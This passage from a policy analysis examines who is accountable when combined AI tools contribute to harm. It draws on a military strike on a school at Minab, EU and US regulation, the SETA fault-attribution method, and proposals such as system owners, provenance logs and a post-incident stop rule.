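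Under American doctrine, officers should also review intelligence from all sources rather than just accept a label from a database. Just Security concludes that the intelligence agency, Centcom's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander all shared this duty. On this view, sharing the duty does not reduce anyone's responsibility. They can still all fail at once, because a lawyer who reads a file containing only the wrong label will find the target lawful.

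Just Security then separates three legal questions that people tend to run together.

- **Did the United States break the law of war?** Just Security thinks a failure to verify would be a violation in itself. The American view allows for a reasonable, good-faith mistake, so the dispute is over whether relying on data that was years out of date was reasonable.
- **Was it a war crime?** The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined it. Just Security thought a mistake based on a stale database fell well short of that standard.
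- **Can anyone be convicted?** Article 92 of the American military code punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor has to show that somebody had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, without having to prove an intention to hit a school.

The UN fact-finding mission disagreed on the second question. According to Torpey, the mission based its war-crime finding on recklessness, because it concluded that the United States had attacked while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The two analyses apply different standards, and they also had different facts available, since Just Security wrote before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If that report is accurate, the warnings are good evidence of recklessness, but they don't prove that anyone knew this building was a school.

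Article 92 is probably the easiest route to a conviction, but it could easily produce a moral crumple zone. It covers only people in uniform, not civilian analysts or software companies, and it works best against someone with a narrow written duty, such as keeping one entry up to date. Whoever set the pace of the campaign or cut the staff who checked for civilians would be much harder to charge.

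None of this would compensate the families, and past cases suggest that payment depends more on politics than on findings of guilt. Just Security compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, in which planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. The United States agreed that year to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, months before the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in April 2000. Relatives of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued both the government and the companies behind the Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the suit in 1992 because the claims arose from combat, and the same reasoning would give Palantir a strong defence. In 1996 the United States still agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

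### Civilian law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider. This is the person or company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that supplies a component must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. A hospital normally counts as a deployer and has lighter duties, such as keeping logs and assigning trained people to oversee the system. But it becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or adapts a system that wasn't high-risk to a high-risk purpose.

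If the hospital writes an orchestrator that joins the fracture classifier to the triage tool and ranks emergency patients, it would probably be the provider of the whole system. Because the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, the hospital would then have to test the system and manage its risks as a whole. This role is the closest current law comes to making someone responsible for the decision picture. A hospital can avoid the role, perhaps unintentionally, by only showing the two outputs side by side on a screen. Nurses still read them as one picture, but the screen may not count as an AI system, in which case nobody is the provider of the combination.

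The duties have also been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which in the 2024 text include many medical devices. For the eight months in between, the rules could apply to the triage tool but not to the classifier that feeds it. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover Maven even if a European army used it.

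#### Paying the injured

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anybody was careless. Nissenbaum had proposed a similar rule thirty years earlier.

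Several of its rules suit combined tools well. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect to it. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, unless the fault lay in the finished product's design. If two companies are liable for an injury worth €200,000, the patient can collect the whole sum from either one, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, so the patient can win without a complete account of what each tool did.

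The Directive works less well when every part meets its specification. In the earlier example of a clean fracture that cut off the blood to a hand, each maker will say that its product was sound. If the hospital wrote the software that connected the products, it may count as the manufacturer of the whole system. If the only connection was staff's habit of reading one screen and typing into another, there may be no defective product to sue over, and the patient would have to prove negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

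### American device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices one product at a time. Most AI devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Reviewers can ask how a product exchanges data with other products, but they assess it for its own stated use. No one sends them the whole set of tools that a hospital has assembled from ten companies.

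Much of that collection may need no review. Software for scheduling or managing beds generally isn't a medical device, although its forecasts can determine how long a patient waits. A decision picture can therefore combine a cleared fracture detector with a bed forecast that no regulator has reviewed. Even FDA clearance of every part would not have revealed a problem like the one in the Stanford experiment.

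Reports of harm have the same limitation. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and they file these reports by device. If two tools each work as their makers promised but together harm a patient, staff would have to suspect one of the products before they thought of filing a report.

### What software can trace

Laws and contracts that divide responsibility by component depend on identifying which component failed. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) describes a way to do this that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The method runs a system on an ordinary image, then on versions altered with fog or blur, and records each module's output. A module deviates if its output changes more than it should. For example, fog may hide an object from a detector, but it should not make the detector report new ones.

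The score of module *i* starts from its failure contribution, *FC<sub>i</sub>*, which is the share of the system's failures in which that module deviated. Dividing by the total for all modules gives

$$\alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}.$$

Suppose a hospital tests its classifier and triage tool this way and the chain fails 40 times. The classifier deviates in 30 of those failures and the triage tool in 20, including 10 in which both do. Their contributions are 0.75 and 0.5, and dividing each by their sum gives scores of 60% and 40%. But if the classifier's mistake caused the triage tool's mistake in all ten shared failures, the classifier started 75% of the failures and the triage tool only 25%. The triage tool's score is too high because the score measures correlation. Chowdhury and D'Souza say that a high score shows association with failure, not definitive responsibility.

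The method was tested on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. The detector scored highest under every kind of distortion. In fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The ranking is useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first, but the scores are doubtful. By the formula, the scores for each distortion should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.05 for brightness and only 0.25 for one kind of noise. They look more like the rate at which each module changed its answer.

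SETA would also have missed the error at Minab. It compares a system with itself, so a module that makes the same error every time passes. Blurring a satellite image does not change a database entry that reads "Guard facility". SETA also divides responsibility only among the modules it records, which leaves out the missing link to the 2019 note, the commander who skips a warning and the manager who bought the tools.

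A better test of causation is to correct one output and run the system again. If the final answer comes out right, that output was a cause. This is fairly easy to do with software. But at Minab, linking the note, comparing old and new images or acting on the warnings might each have prevented the strike. If so, each omission was a full cause, and no calculation can divide the blame among them.

### Proposals for assigning ownership

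#### One owner for the whole system

The simplest proposal is to name one person who answers for the combined picture, however many companies supply its parts. A rough calculation shows why this could help. Let *p* be the chance that an entry is wrong, *L* the blame for acting on it and *c* the effort of checking, with both measured in hours of work. If *n* people would share the blame equally, each has a selfish reason to check only when

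$$\frac{pL}{n} > c.$$

Suppose *p* is 1%, *L* is 1,000 hours and a check takes two hours. A single owner faces an expected loss of ten hours, so they make the check. If ten people share the blame, each faces an expected loss of one hour, so none of them checks. Joint liability under the EU Directive avoids this problem for companies, because each can be held liable for the full damages.

Conscientious people check anyway, and an owner can easily end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This happens when a hospital gives a doctor the title but not the power to switch off a tool, delay an update or pay for a test of the whole system. The role is worth creating if the owner can refuse to put the system into use and the hospital still pays for any harm.

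An owner also needs to hear about doubts. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after a concern is reported. These questions are more useful than asking who pressed the button. The analyst recorded the changes in 2019. If a procedure had sent such notes to a named owner, who had to accept or reject each one by a deadline, the entry would have been much less likely to remain for seven years.

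#### Shared incident reports

Aviation has a good model for separating finding out what went wrong from assigning blame. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the regulator waives some penalties for unintentional violations that they report. Hospitals could do the same for failures that arise between tools, where no single device is obviously at fault. The reports would need to list all the connected tools and their versions, because a company that sees only complaints about its own product can't recognise a bad combination.

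Military secrecy makes this much harder. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes The Intercept's judgement that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible". An inspector with security clearance could still keep a list of the strikes that used AI and publish totals. The companies need some of this information too, since Anthropic, for example, can't correct a fault in how the military uses Claude if it never learns of it.

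#### Logs of where each item came from

A provenance log records the source of each item in the picture, its date, who last checked it and which other items depend on it. In the launcher example, it would show the analysts that the three agreeing reports came from one old database entry. For the Minab school, it might have shown a label that nobody had checked against recent images.

Logs are cheap to keep, and in Europe the AI Act will eventually require high-risk systems to record events. But logs contain only what reaches the system, so even a perfect log inside Maven would not have included the 2019 note. They are also of little use to outsiders if the organisation under investigation controls them, so a hospital or an army should keep a copy with an independent body.

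#### A duty to stop

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, observes that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could apply before anyone settles who is to blame. If a strike hits a school because of an outdated label in a database, other entries may be wrong too, and every further strike on an unchecked entry carries the same risk.

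Commanders would object that an enemy could exploit a general pause, or even fake an incident to cause one. A narrower rule would address most of that objection by suspending only strikes on fixed sites whose labels nobody had checked against recent images. The rest of the campaign would continue. Congress's response has so far been less targeted. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation.
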